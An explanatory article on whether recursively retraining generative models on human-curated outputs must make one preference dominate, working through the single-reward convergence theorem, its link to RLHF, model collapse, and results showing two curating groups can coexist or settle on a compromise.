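# Does recursive retraining always reinforce one dominant preference?

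## The retraining loop and the claim about it

A generative model is a program that learns from a large set of examples and then produces new text, images or sound resembling them. Recursive retraining means training each new version of such a model on data that includes outputs of earlier versions. Developers sometimes do this on purpose because they are running short of human-made material, and sometimes by accident because they gather data from the web, where people have already posted outputs of earlier models. People usually post only the outputs they like, so the next model learns from a selection shaped by their preferences, and people then select from its outputs in the same way. Since about 2024, researchers have asked where this process leads, and in particular whether one preference must come to dominate what the models produce.

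### One round of the loop

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with Midjourney, an image-generating service. A user types a request (the paper's example is "butterfly going to the bathroom") and Midjourney returns four pictures. The user picks one and asks for it at a higher resolution. The builders of JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, included only pictures that users had enlarged. Anyone who trains a model on JourneyDB therefore trains it on the pictures users chose, without the three they rejected.

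Each round has three steps: a model generates outputs, a curator selects some of them (curation), and the next model trains on the selection. The curator is a user in the Midjourney case, but it can also be a paid rater, a developer, or a reward model, which is a second program trained to predict human ratings. The loop is closed if no outside data enters after the start. Otherwise, the developer mixes in outside data each round, such as new human-made pictures or a fixed reference set.

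The new model is trained without the losing pictures or any score. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this distinguishes the loop from ordinary preference training, in which the developer explicitly supplies comparisons or a reward. Here the preference affects the new model only through the composition of the training set. A developer could run the third step without knowing that any preference was involved.

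To calculate anything, one needs a rule for how the curator chooses. The usual one starts by giving each output x a reward r(x), a number that expresses how much the curator likes it. The curator sees a candidate pool of K outputs and keeps one. Under Bradley–Terry choice (also called the Luce rule when K is larger than 2), the chance of keeping a given output is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

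P(keep x₁) = exp r(x₁) / [exp r(x₁) + exp r(x₂) + … + exp r(x_K)]

If four pictures have rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 13.8. The user therefore enlarges the best picture 53% of the time, each of the two middle ones 20%, and the worst 7%. Adding ten to all four rewards wouldn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. With a pool of two, the user picks the better output 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3.

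The rule realistically allows for mistakes and whims. It is less realistic in assuming that the odds between two pictures stay the same whatever else is in the pool. A person looking at three near-identical butterflies and one odd one may well not choose that way.

Theorists mostly assume that the retrained model reproduces the mix of selected outputs exactly. A kind of output then gains share if it wins more often than one time in K on average, where K is the number of outputs in the pool. Ferbach and colleagues show that one round multiplies an output's probability by a factor between 0 and K, so with four pictures on the screen, no kind of picture can more than quadruple its share in one round.

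### Where the claim comes from

The claim that recursive training loops "inevitably reinforce a single dominant preference over time" is worded this way in Falahati's (2026) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*. The thesis summarises earlier work on curation by one fixed preference and reports the claim as a concern arising from that work. The abstract does not attribute the concern to anyone, and Falahati goes on to argue against it.

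The concern plausibly arose from a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that a closed loop curated by one fixed reward will concentrate on the outputs with the highest reward. The theorem applies only when there is one fixed reward, but Falahati words the concern without any condition. Ferbach and colleagues were more guarded about the wider consequences, writing that in a filtered internet biases "may emerge or strengthen".

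Falahati also accepts that one party's preferences can come to dominate, and disputes only that this is inevitable. Falahati's thesis shows that a stable balance is possible when several preferences guide the curation together. When different parties curate one after another, there is a range of outcomes, and in one of them a single party's preferences dominate.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) challenge a closely related claim, which they call the prevailing view, that such loops "inevitably lead to collapse". Collapse means the loss of all but a narrow set of outputs. This differs from one preference winning out over another, and the distinction is important here.

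### Three things the claim can mean

"Reinforcing a single dominant preference" could mean that the outputs become less varied, or that the loop satisfies one preference more and more, so that the average reward measured by that preference keeps rising. It could also mean that one group's preference displaces another's, so that the outputs the second group likes become rare or vanish, and only this third meaning is dominance in the full sense.

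Output can become less varied and average reward can rise without one group losing out to another. Suppose a third of a model's answers are garbled at the start. Nobody likes them, so every curator tends to pass them over, and after some rounds hardly any remain. The output is now less varied because a whole category has nearly disappeared, and every group's average reward has risen, but no group has lost anything to another.

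Variety can even increase while one group gets fewer of the answers it prefers. If a model goes from giving 90% long answers to giving 70% short ones, the mix becomes more even, and entropy, the standard measure of spread, rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. But the share of long answers falls by two-thirds, from 90% to 30%, which is a loss for people who prefer them. Most papers plot entropy or average reward, but neither curve shows whether one preference dominates unless one also knows whose preferred answers account for the change.

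### Collapse without a curator

A model can also lose variety when nobody selects anything. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which each model trains on its predecessor's unselected output, and called the result "model collapse". They trace it to three errors that compound over the generations: a finite sample misses rare outputs, a model may be too simple to represent the data it learns from, and the training procedure may fail to find the best available fit.

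Sampling error alone can make one output take over, even when nobody's preference is involved. Suppose a model has a finite list of possible outputs and copies the frequencies in its training set perfectly. Each generation trains on a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs, so an output missing from one sample can never come back. Outputs disappear until one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of any particular output being the survivor equals its share of the original data. If 30% of the original answers are short and the rest are long, short answers have a 30% chance of taking over.

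They also ran the loop on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. The model trained on the real text reached a perplexity of 34 (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text; lower is better). Models trained on generated text, with none of the original data kept, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each round kept a random tenth of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

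Later work has qualified the finding. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers and judged the catastrophic versions avoidable in practice, though they still expect models to lose some rare kinds of data. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

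Curation pushes towards whatever the curator likes, whereas copying error has no preferred direction. The part of copying error that comes from sampling also disappears as the samples grow, but curation is just as strong when the sample is unlimited and the next model learns it perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues assume such perfect learning in their closed-loop theorem, and the concentration still follows.

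The literature sometimes conflates retraining with curation and retraining without it. In an appendix, Falahati and colleagues list an earlier version of the Shumailov work among studies in which a single reward curates the outputs, although it has no such reward. Ferbach and colleagues had already cited the same work as an example of research that omitted curation, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for future work. Evidence of model collapse in general is therefore weak evidence about what retraining does to preferences.

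### Short answers and long answers

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. A model answers questions in one of two styles, short (A) or long (B), which are equally good in every other respect. Members of group 1 give A a higher reward than B by an amount g, the preference gap, and members of group 2 favor B by the same amount. Group 1 curates each pool of K candidates with probability q, its preference share, and group 2 does so with probability 1 − q. The variable a is the share of short answers in the model's current output.

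This is a simplified version of the set-up that Falahati and colleagues analyse. They also test a similar one on a real language model, with rewards for hitting one of two word counts.

q is a share of selections, not of people. If a tenth of a service's users do nine-tenths of the enlarging, their q is 0.9. Users who never select anything have no weight.

In an example round with a pool of two, half the answers are short (a = 0.5), group 1 makes 60% of the selections (q = 0.6), and the gap is 1.

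- A quarter of the pools contain two short answers, and a short answer is bound to win.
- Another quarter contain two long ones, and a long answer is bound to win.
- The remaining half contain one of each. Group 1 picks the short answer 73% of the time and group 2 picks it 27% of the time, which averages out, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, to about 55%.

Short answers therefore make up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 52%, of the selected data, and the next model starts from a = 0.52. Group 1's lead in selections gives it a rather small advantage, partly because half of the pools contained only one style and partly because both groups often pick the style they like less.

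Dominance means that a goes to 1 (or to 0) even though both groups keep selecting, while coexistence means that a settles in between. Which happens depends on K, q and g, how the developer combines the two groups' choices, whether fresh data comes in, and whether the groups' tastes stay the same.

The example leaves out medium-length answers that both groups could accept, so any gain for one group is a loss for the other, and the three meanings of the claim coincide at the extremes. At a = 1, style no longer varies, group 1 is as satisfied as it can be, and group 2 is not satisfied at all.

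### What could settle "inevitably"

The word "inevitably" makes the claim universal, so one valid counterexample refutes it. In the example, a single loop in which both groups keep selecting and a provably stays away from 0 and 1 would be enough. Falahati and colleagues offer a proof of this kind for large pools and for groups whose favourite outputs are sufficiently distinct. If the proof holds, the claim is false. But a counterexample in an idealised model with perfect retraining gives little guidance on how many real systems resemble it. Proofs that one preference wins are limited in the same way, since they cover only the loops that meet their assumptions.

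Even a sound proof of inevitability may matter less than it seems to, because it may not show how long the loop takes to reach its end state. In the finite-list model above, collapse onto one output is certain without curation. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected wait grows in proportion to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original data, and for datasets of present-day size they put it at trillions of models. Curation can act much faster. If group 1 made every selection in the worked round, a would go from 50% to 62% in a single step, and a larger dataset would not delay it.

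Experiments involve models of limited size, imperfect training and modest samples, which the proofs leave out. They show whether an effect is large enough to notice, but they are too short to show that it never stops. Ferbach and colleagues, for example, retrained their image model ten times. Experiments also provide little evidence of how much actual users disagree, because the experimenter usually writes the rewards.

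Observations of deployed systems reflect the choices of real curators, but also everything else the company does. Outsiders rarely know q, K or the proportion of fresh data. If a chatbot's answers grow more alike from one version to the next, the cause may be curation, a change in the original training data, or the developer's decision to make answers shorter.

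## Theory: one fixed preference

The easiest loop to analyse is a closed one in which one curator, or several with identical tastes, makes every selection. In the running example, this means group 1 always chooses (q = 1). Ferbach and colleagues worked out where such a loop ends, and later theorists have reused their equations.

### The update rule

Write p(x) for the probability that the current model produces output x. The curator sees K outputs, drawn independently from that model, and keeps one. For x to be the one kept, it has to fill one of the K places in the pool and then win from there. Any given place holds x with probability p(x). Only one place can win, so the chances for the K places simply add up to K · p(x) · w(x), where w(x) is the chance that x beats K − 1 random rivals from the same model. Ferbach and colleagues combine K and w(x) into a single factor:

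H(x) = average of K · exp r(x) / [exp r(x) + exp r(x₂) + … + exp r(x_K)]

The average runs over all the rivals x₂ to x_K that x might meet. If the next model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, then

p_next(x) = p(x) · H(x)

This holds for any pool size. H(x) is the expected advantage of output x. The output gains share when H(x) is above 1 and loses share when H(x) is below 1.

An output's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common, because its rivals come from the current model. In a model that gives mostly short answers, a short answer mostly competes with other short answers, and the curator has no reason to prefer one over another. With a pool of two and a gap of 1, H for short answers is 1.23 when they make up half of the output and 1.05 when they make up 89%.

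### Very large pools

H is hard to calculate because it averages over every possible set of rivals, but it simplifies when the pool is very large. The rivals' average exponential reward is then almost exactly the model's own average, M, and x is a negligible part of the pool, so H(x) approaches exp r(x) / M.

M is the same for every output, so it drops out of any comparison between two outputs. Each round multiplies the odds of x against y by exp[r(x) − r(y)], and after t rounds

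p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

where p₀ is the starting model. Theorists call this an exponential tilt. The starting model still matters after any number of rounds, but its influence is a fixed factor, while the influence of the reward grows exponentially.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) point out in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that no human can look through infinitely many candidates. The formula describes an extreme case, and the running example shows roughly how far small pools are from it.

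### Group 1 chooses alone

Short answers (A) start as half of the output, and group 1 gives them a reward 1 point higher than long answers (B). With a very large pool, the odds of A against B start even and grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72, each round. After five rounds the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so A's share of the output is a = 148.4 / 149.4, or 99.3%.

With K = 2, a pool holds two short answers with probability a² and one of each style with probability 2a(1 − a). Short answers win 73.1% of the mixed pools, so

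a_next = a² + 2a(1 − a) · 0.731 = a + 0.462 · a(1 − a)

The first round takes a from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.462 × 0.25 = 0.616. The second takes it to 0.616 + 0.462 × 0.237 = 0.725, and so on:

| Round | Share of short answers, K = 2 | Share of short answers, very large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 99.3% |

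A pool of four, like Midjourney's, would give 68% after the first round. A smaller pool slows the loop but doesn't change where it ends up. Five rounds with a pool of two move the model about as far as 2.6 rounds with a very large one. Once long answers are rare, each further round removes slightly less than half of the remaining ones with a pool of two, and nearly two-thirds with a very large pool.

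### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a model on preferences. The developer first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then adjusts the generative model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In symbols, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

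average reward under π − β · KL(π, p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β is the weight of the penalty. The π that maximizes the quantity above is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This is because the quantity equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are the same.

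Comparing this with the formula for the loop gives β = 1/t. With very large pools, t rounds of picking winners and retraining on them produce the same model as one run of RLHF on the original model with a penalty weight of 1/t. The equivalent weight is 1 after one round and 0.01 after a hundred. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because copying the winners seems quite different from maximising a reward.

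Each round on its own is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1, but the penalty is for moving away from the previous round's model rather than the original. Because the previous round's model has already moved, the effective penalty for moving away from the original falls towards zero as retraining continues. A developer who runs RLHF once controls how far the model may move by choosing β, but nobody makes that choice in a closed loop.

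The match is exact only in the large-pool limit. Ferbach and colleagues note that a small pool itself slows the process, since H can never exceed K. In the running example, five rounds with K = 2 correspond to a β of about 0.38 instead of 0.2.

### Why the reward climbs to its ceiling

The exponential formula already suggests where the loop is going, but it covers only very large pools. For any pool of two or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove a result about the average of exp r(x), the exponential reward. Let r* be the top reward, meaning the lowest ceiling that no output of the starting model exceeds. Their Lemma 2.2 is the inequality

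next average of exp r ≥ current average of exp r + [(K − 1)/K] · (current variance of exp r) / exp r*

The variance measures how much the outputs differ in quality, as the curator judges it. The curator's choices raise the average quickly when the outputs differ a lot, and do not raise it when they are all equally good.

The proof compares the curator with someone who picks from the pool at random. A random pick returns the pool's average exponential reward. A pick under the Luce rule returns more, and the surplus works out as the sum of the squared differences between all pairs in the pool, divided by K times the pool's total exponential reward. Three facts then give the lemma:

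- A pool of K contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs.
- The squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance.
- The pool's total exponential reward is at most K · exp r*.

The published proof prints its inequality signs the wrong way round at this step, but the argument works once they are reversed.

In the running example, we can set the rewards to 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones. The exponential reward then starts with an average of 1.86 and a variance of 0.74. With K = 2, the lemma guarantees that the average rises by at least 0.14 in the first round, and it actually rises by 0.20.

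The average can never exceed exp r*, and each round raises it by at least a fixed multiple of the variance. The variances of all the rounds therefore have a finite sum, so the variance must shrink to zero. It can grow at first, however. If short answers start at 10%, the variance grows until they reach half, then falls.

The average also can't level off below its maximum. Ferbach and colleagues show that the share of outputs within any given distance of the top reward starts above zero and never falls from one round to the next. As long as the average is clearly below its maximum, these outputs keep the variance away from zero, so the average keeps rising.

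### Where the loop ends

Theorem 2.1 describes the final mix of outputs. It has one extra condition, that the starting model produces top-reward outputs with some positive probability. The loop then converges to

p*(x) = p₀(x) / P₀(top) if r(x) = r*, and 0 otherwise

where P₀(top) is the probability that the starting model produces a top-reward output. In words, the limit is the starting model with everything below the top reward deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1.

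H(x) depends on x only through its reward, so the probabilities of all top-reward outputs grow by the same factor in each round and their proportions to one another never change. The rest of the proof shows that their combined share approaches 100%. Lemma 2.2 is not enough for this, because probability could still concentrate on outputs just below the top reward. To rule that out, Ferbach and colleagues consider a region containing the top-reward outputs and those just below them, and make it so narrow that the outputs below the top hold very little of its probability. Top-reward outputs always have the largest H, so whenever the region gains probability, they gain at least a fixed fraction of that amount. Their share therefore approaches 100% as the region's share does.

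Lemma 2.2 still applies if the starting model has zero probability of producing the best possible output, as could happen when only one image in a continuous range is perfect. The outputs get ever closer to the best image, but there is no final distribution for the model to converge to.

The theorem implies that even the curator's own second favourite eventually disappears. Suppose group 1 likes medium-length answers almost as much as short ones, with a reward only 0.01 lower. Medium answers still vanish, but slowly. If the two styles start level and the pool is very large, short answers lead by only 52.5 to 47.5 after ten rounds, and they take 500 rounds to outnumber medium ones by 148 to 1. Over the number of rounds anyone is likely to run, the two styles would therefore remain almost equally common.

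### What the proof assumes

Four assumptions about the loop carry the argument.

The curator applies one unchanging reward, so the exponents add up to t · r(x) in the large-pool formula and each round pushes in the same direction. If r changed between rounds, the top-ranked output in one round could rank lower in the next, and there would be no fixed r* for the average to climb towards. The assumption excludes curators who disagree with one another and a curator whose taste shifts with exposure to the model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shift.

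The loop is closed, so each round only multiplies an output's probability by H. If H is below 1 in every round, that probability can shrink toward zero. Fresh data would add some probability back each round, and Ferbach and colleagues prove separate results for that case.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model can fit any distribution exactly. Maximum-likelihood training makes the training examples as probable as possible, so an unrestricted model does best by copying their distribution. This lets them replace "the next model" with "the selected outputs" in their equations. They don't specify a training algorithm, so the result applies to any method that achieves a perfect fit. A real model may be unable to give short answers more often without also making them vaguer, and p · H would then no longer describe its next version.

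The proof is for unlimited samples, so it can use probabilities instead of the counts in a real training set. With a finite set, a rare top-reward output could disappear by chance before selection made it common, and the loop would then converge on outputs with lower reward.

The results also assume that the curator follows the Luce rule and that the reward has an upper limit. Ferbach and colleagues consider the upper limit reasonable for images, since pixel values lie in a bounded range and any continuous reward on such a range is bounded. The lemma and the theorem hold for any pool size K of at least 2, and only the exponential formula and the exact match with RLHF require K to approach infinity.

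Zhao and colleagues have since relaxed the assumptions about the curator, letting raters' scores vary randomly around a shared reward. The closed loop still converges to the outputs that score best on average. This random disagreement doesn't systematically favour any type of output, so it differs from a split between two groups with opposite tastes.

### Ties

Outputs that tie for the top reward all remain, in their starting proportions to one another. Suppose a model gives 20% short, 10% medium and 70% long answers, and the curator likes short and medium answers equally and long ones less. Repeated retraining converges to two-thirds short and one-third medium answers.

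Ferbach and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that generates points on a plane. The points form eight clusters, and the reward is equally high around four of them. After four rounds of closed-loop retraining, the model kept all four high-reward clusters and dropped the others. The variance of the reward fell towards zero, but the points remained spread across the plane.

How much variety a single reward removes therefore depends on how finely it distinguishes between outputs. If the curator is a program that only checks whether code passes its tests, all passing solutions tie for the top score, and the loop preserves their original mix. Likewise, a curator who rejects only garbled answers doesn't change the ratio of short to long ones. But if the curator scores each solution for elegance to three decimal places, ties will be rare and the loop will converge on a narrow set of solutions.

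Exact ties are easily broken, however. Zhao and colleagues prove that the limit of a closed loop is unstable under bounded changes to the reward. In the running example, if A and B tie, a stays at 50% forever, but even a slight lasting advantage for A eventually brings a to 100%. Finite sampling also breaks ties, through the same slow random drift that occurs without curation.

### The starting model

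An output that the starting model never produces can't appear later, because H multiplies its probability, which is zero. The top reward r* is therefore the highest reward among outputs the starting model can produce, and it may be well below the reward of the best output the curator could imagine. For example, if the starting model gives only long answers, group 1 will never see a short one, even if it makes every selection for a thousand rounds.

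Ferbach and colleagues make the same point in a lemma about fixed points, which are mixes of outputs that a round of the loop leaves unchanged. A mix is a fixed point exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. A model that gives only long answers is therefore at a fixed point, even though group 1 would prefer something else, because the curator can only choose among the model's outputs.

Being rare is a much smaller obstacle than being absent. If short answers start at 0.1% of the output, they exceed half of it after seven rounds with a very large pool, and after 18 rounds with a pool of two. Complete absence may be unusual in practice, since language models typically give every possible text some tiny probability. But an output that appears once in a billion draws may never enter a finite pool, which has the same effect as being absent.

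### From the theorem to the claim

Ferbach and colleagues assume that a single reward applies from the first round of retraining, and they derive what happens to the model's outputs. Outputs compete under that reward, but the proof includes no second preference, so the theorem can't show that recursive retraining must make one of several preferences dominant.

In the running example, the theorem covers q = 1 and, by symmetry, q = 0. Falahati and colleagues treat these as the two special cases of their model in which only one reward guides the curation. At q = 1, long answers vanish, and people who like them lose because they have no say in the selection. We can't directly infer from the theorem what happens at q = 0.6, or even q = 0.99.

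The theorem would apply to a mixed population if it behaved like a single curator with intermediate tastes, so that the combined choices of groups 1 and 2 always matched those of some fixed reward. The outputs that reward ranked highest would then take over. But this match would need its own proof, and there is no obvious reason why it should hold for every pool size and every way of combining the groups.

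In an appendix, Ferbach and colleagues sketch a version of the update in which the reward varies at random from one selection to the next. They observe that different rewards may not share the same top outputs, so the loop might converge differently. They suggest that one reward may dominate the mixture, for instance if its scores vary much more between outputs than the others' do, and that the model may then collapse onto the outputs that reward scores highest. They leave this possibility to future work.

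The theorem implies that if one party's fixed reward governs every selection in a closed loop, outputs that only other people prefer will disappear, however many such people there are. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments that fit this pattern, with the favoured class taking up a growing share of the output. A developer who filters data with one frozen reward model comes close to meeting the theorem's condition. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of image datasets. It includes generated images selected by a reward model trained on ratings from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, whose documentation warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Those raters surely disagreed about many pictures, but once a developer has trained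 a single reward model on their ratings and stopped updating it, every selection follows the same reward.

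## Theory: several preferences choosing in the same round

Falahati and colleagues study a loop in which two groups with different tastes both make selections. As in the running example, a random draw before each selection decides which group's preference applies to the whole pool, with reward r₁ used with probability q and reward r₂ with probability 1 − q. A training set contains many such selections, so both preferences shape every round. The loop is still closed, and the retraining is still perfect.

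The draw does not depend on the candidates, so a group makes its full share of the selections even when the pool contains almost nothing it likes. Much of what follows depends on this.

### The update with two preferences

With a very large pool, one round changes the model as follows:

p_next(x) = p(x) · [q · exp r₁(x) / Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp r₂(x) / Z₂]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the current model's averages of exp r₁ and exp r₂. With one reward, there was only one such average, and it cancelled out of any comparison between two outputs. With two rewards, the two terms have different divisors that change each round, so the odds of one output against another no longer grow by a constant factor.

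Z₁ measures how well the current model's output already matches group 1's preference. When short answers are scarce, Z₁ is low, and dividing by it gives each short answer a large boost from group 1. With q = 0.3 and a preference gap of g = 3, one round multiplies the share of short answers by about 5.1 when they make up 1% of the output, and by 0.64 when they make up half.

We can also think of this as a quota, with group 1 supplying 30% of the next training set whatever the model currently produces. Even when short answers are rare, a very large pool contains some, and group 1 concentrates its selections on those few. Small pools protect short answers less, since most contain none when short answers are rare.

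The quota matters more than the mere presence of two tastes. Suppose instead that each group's number of selections rose and fell in proportion to how well the model served it, that is, to Z₁ and Z₂. The divisors would then cancel, leaving

p_next(x) proportional to p(x) · [q · exp r₁(x) + (1 − q) · exp r₂(x)]

The bracket is now a fixed number for each output. Its logarithm acts as a single fixed reward, so the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues applies again. In the running example, whichever group had the larger q would end up with all the probability.

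### Where short and long answers settle

Falahati and colleagues give bounds on the final split, but for the two-style example their update can be solved exactly. Write E for e^g. Group 1's average is Z₁ = aE + 1 − a, and group 2's is Z₂ = a + (1 − a)E. If both styles are present and their shares have stopped changing, the bracket in the update must equal 1 for each of them:

- for short answers, qE/Z₁ + (1 − q)/Z₂ = 1
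- for long answers, q/Z₁ + (1 − q)E/Z₂ = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by E − 1 gives q/Z₁ = (1 − q)/Z₂. Putting in the expressions for Z₁ and Z₂ and solving for a gives the resting share:

a* = [q(e^g + 1) − 1] / (e^g − 1)

With q = 0.3 and g = 3, e^g is 20.1, so a* = (0.3 × 21.1 − 1) / 19.1, or about 28%. With g = 1, it is (0.3 × 3.72 − 1) / 1.72, or about 7%. Group 1 makes 30% of the selections in both cases, but with g = 1 the model's share of short answers ends up at less than a quarter of that 30%.

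The formula gives a positive share only if

q > 1 / (1 + e^g)

Below this survival threshold, short answers disappear even though group 1 keeps selecting. The threshold is 27% for a gap of 1 and 4.7% for a gap of 3. It equals the chance that a member of the group, shown one answer of each style, picks the style they like less.

To confirm the threshold, suppose short answers are already very rare. Z₁ is then close to 1 and Z₂ close to E, so one round multiplies their share by qE + (1 − q)/E. At g = 1, this factor is 1.07 for q = 0.3, and short answers recover. For q = 0.25 it is 0.96, and they die out. A group that makes a quarter of all selections in every round can therefore lose its style completely, so the same model allows both full dominance and coexistence.

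Starting from equal shares, the two cases with q = 0.3 develop as follows:

| Round | Share of short answers, g = 1 | Share of short answers, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 40.8% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 33.7% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 21.5% | 27.9% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Limit | 6.7% | 27.9% |

The loop settles within a few rounds when preferences are strong. With weak preferences, the minority's share is still twice its final value after ten rounds, so anyone who stopped there would overestimate how much the minority finally keeps.

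The difference comes from what each group selects at the resting point. With g = 3, 89% of group 1's selections are short answers. With g = 1, only 16% are, because long answers are so plentiful in the pool and group 1 likes them only a little less. Most of group 1's selections then reinforce the style it likes less, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Group 2's selections leak too, but a far smaller share of them, because the it likes the common style. The final split therefore exaggerates the majority's lead. The distance of a* from 50% is (e^g + 1)/(e^g − 1) times that of q, a factor of 2.16 at g = 1 and 1.10 at g = 3.

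The update extends to any number of preferences. If there are M groups, and each prefers its own style to every other by the same gap g, the same steps give a threshold of 1/(e^g + M − 1), provided that the other groups' styles survive. For ten groups and a gap of 1, the threshold is 8.5%. An equal share would be 10%, so a group only slightly smaller than average would lose its style.

### The general argument

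Falahati and colleagues prove their results for outputs of any kind, including images, where no two outputs are exactly alike. They therefore work with regions of outputs, called basins. A preference's basin is the set of outputs whose reward is within a small margin ε of that preference's maximum. They assume the rewards are bounded, the two basins don't overlap, and the starting model gives each basin some probability.

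The first step, Lemma 3, shows that the share of outputs outside the two basins tends to zero. It assumes that the bracket in the update is at most some number ρ below 1 for every outside output in every round, a condition called outside domination. Each round then multiplies the outside share by at most ρ. In the running example, with g = 1 and q = 0.5, we can add garbled answers that both groups give a reward of −2. If the model starts with a third of each kind of answer, garbled answers fall to 3.5% after one round and 0.3% after two.

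Strictly, the assumption covers every round of the loop, because Z₁ and Z₂ depend on the current model. A mediocre answer can gain share for a few rounds if most of the starting model's answers are worse. But the outside share still vanishes if the assumption holds from some later round onwards.

They also iterated the update numerically to check this lemma, and the outside share fell exponentially. According to the text, it fell much faster when the two favourites were far apart, but the table shows almost the same rate at every distance, so only the exponential decline seems secure.

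The second step is to find how the remaining probability divides between the basins. Let Δ₁ be the drop in group 1's reward between its own maximum and the other group's basin, up to the margin ε. The leakage factor is

κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε))

and κ₂ is the same quantity for group 2. A small κ₁ means that group 1 rarely reinforces the other basin. Lemma 4 states that if the share a of the first basin settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, then that value lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. As leakage vanishes, both ends close in on q.

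Lemma 4 presupposes that the share settles and that neither basin dies out. Lemma 5 removes both presuppositions, at the price of requiring q to be larger than κ₁ and smaller than 1 − κ₂. The proof counts only group 1's contribution to its own basin and ignores any help from group 2. Once the outside share is negligible, this gives

a_next ≥ q · a / [a + κ₁(1 − a)]

If a is below (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁), the denominator is smaller than q, so a must grow and can't stay below that level. The same argument for group 2 gives an upper limit, so a ends up confined between the two. This rules out dominance in any closed loop that meets the assumptions, so in the idealised model, recursive retraining doesn't always reinforce one dominant preference.

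The bounds are looser than the exact solution because the proof discards part of the evidence. In the two-style example, we can set ε to zero, which makes κ₁ equal to e^(−g). At g = 3 and q = 0.3, the lemmas place the share between 26% and 32%, and the true share is 28%. At g = 1, κ₁ is 0.37, so Lemma 5 does not guarantee that short answers survive at q = 0.3, although they do. The lemma gives a sufficient condition for survival, and the exact threshold in this example is lower.

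The remaining results describe the surviving mixture. Theorem 3 says that any distribution the loop approaches, at least along some sequence of rounds, splits into one part in each basin. Theorem 6 says that if both parts have positive weight, the variance of reward i stays above

a(1 − a) · (Δᵢ − 2ε)²

when Δᵢ exceeds 2ε. Under a single fixed reward, the variance of that reward always went to zero. Here it persists because each group keeps meeting answers that the other group likes. The theorem adds little evidence against dominance beyond Lemma 5, since it takes the survival of both basins as given. Nor does positive variance imply a generous split. At a 7% share of short answers the variance is positive too.

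### An output that both groups accept

The two-style example has no middle ground, and outside domination in effect rules out any middle ground good enough to grow. To see what happens without that assumption, we can add medium-length answers (C), which both groups value at h, between 0 and g. Suppose the groups make equal numbers of selections (q = 0.5), and short and long answers start equally common.

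By symmetry, short and long answers remain equally common and Z₁ equals Z₂. If medium answers have share c, the common value is

Z = c · e^h + (1 − c) · (e^g + 1)/2

One round multiplies the share of medium answers by e^h/Z. This factor is above 1 exactly when

e^h > (e^g + 1)/2

and the condition doesn't depend on c. If it holds, medium answers gain share in every round until nothing else is left. If the inequality runs the other way, they vanish.

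The border is at h = 0.62 when g = 1 and at h = 2.36 when g = 3. A halfway compromise, with h = g/2, is never good enough, because e^(g/2) is less than the average of e^g and 1. For large gaps the border approaches g − 0.69, so the compromise is good enough only if each group, in a direct comparison, would choose its own favourite over the compromise at most about twice as often as the reverse.

If g = 3 and h = 2.5, the odds of a medium answer relative to the other two styles combined grow by 16% per round. If medium answers start at 1% of the output, they make up more than half of it after 32 rounds and eventually displace both favourites.

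So several preferences can still lead to a single output. Each group receives an average reward of 2.5 from medium answers alone, compared with the 1.5 it would receive from an even mix of short and long answers. The answers no longer vary, but neither group's preference has displaced the other's, and both groups are better off by their own measure.

Falahati and colleagues acknowledge the possibility in an appendix. They call an outside output that breaks the domination condition "an additional compromise basin" and say it should be included among the basins or treated with their extension to more preferences. In simulations, they also see the model merge onto a compromise when the two favourites lie close together. But neither remedy restores the theorem. One could raise ε until medium answers counted as nearly optimal for both groups, but the two basins would then overlap, and medium answers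 would also violate the separation that the leakage bounds assume. The extension assigns each preference its own basin and selection weight, but medium answers are nobody's favourite, so they have no selection weight to converge to.

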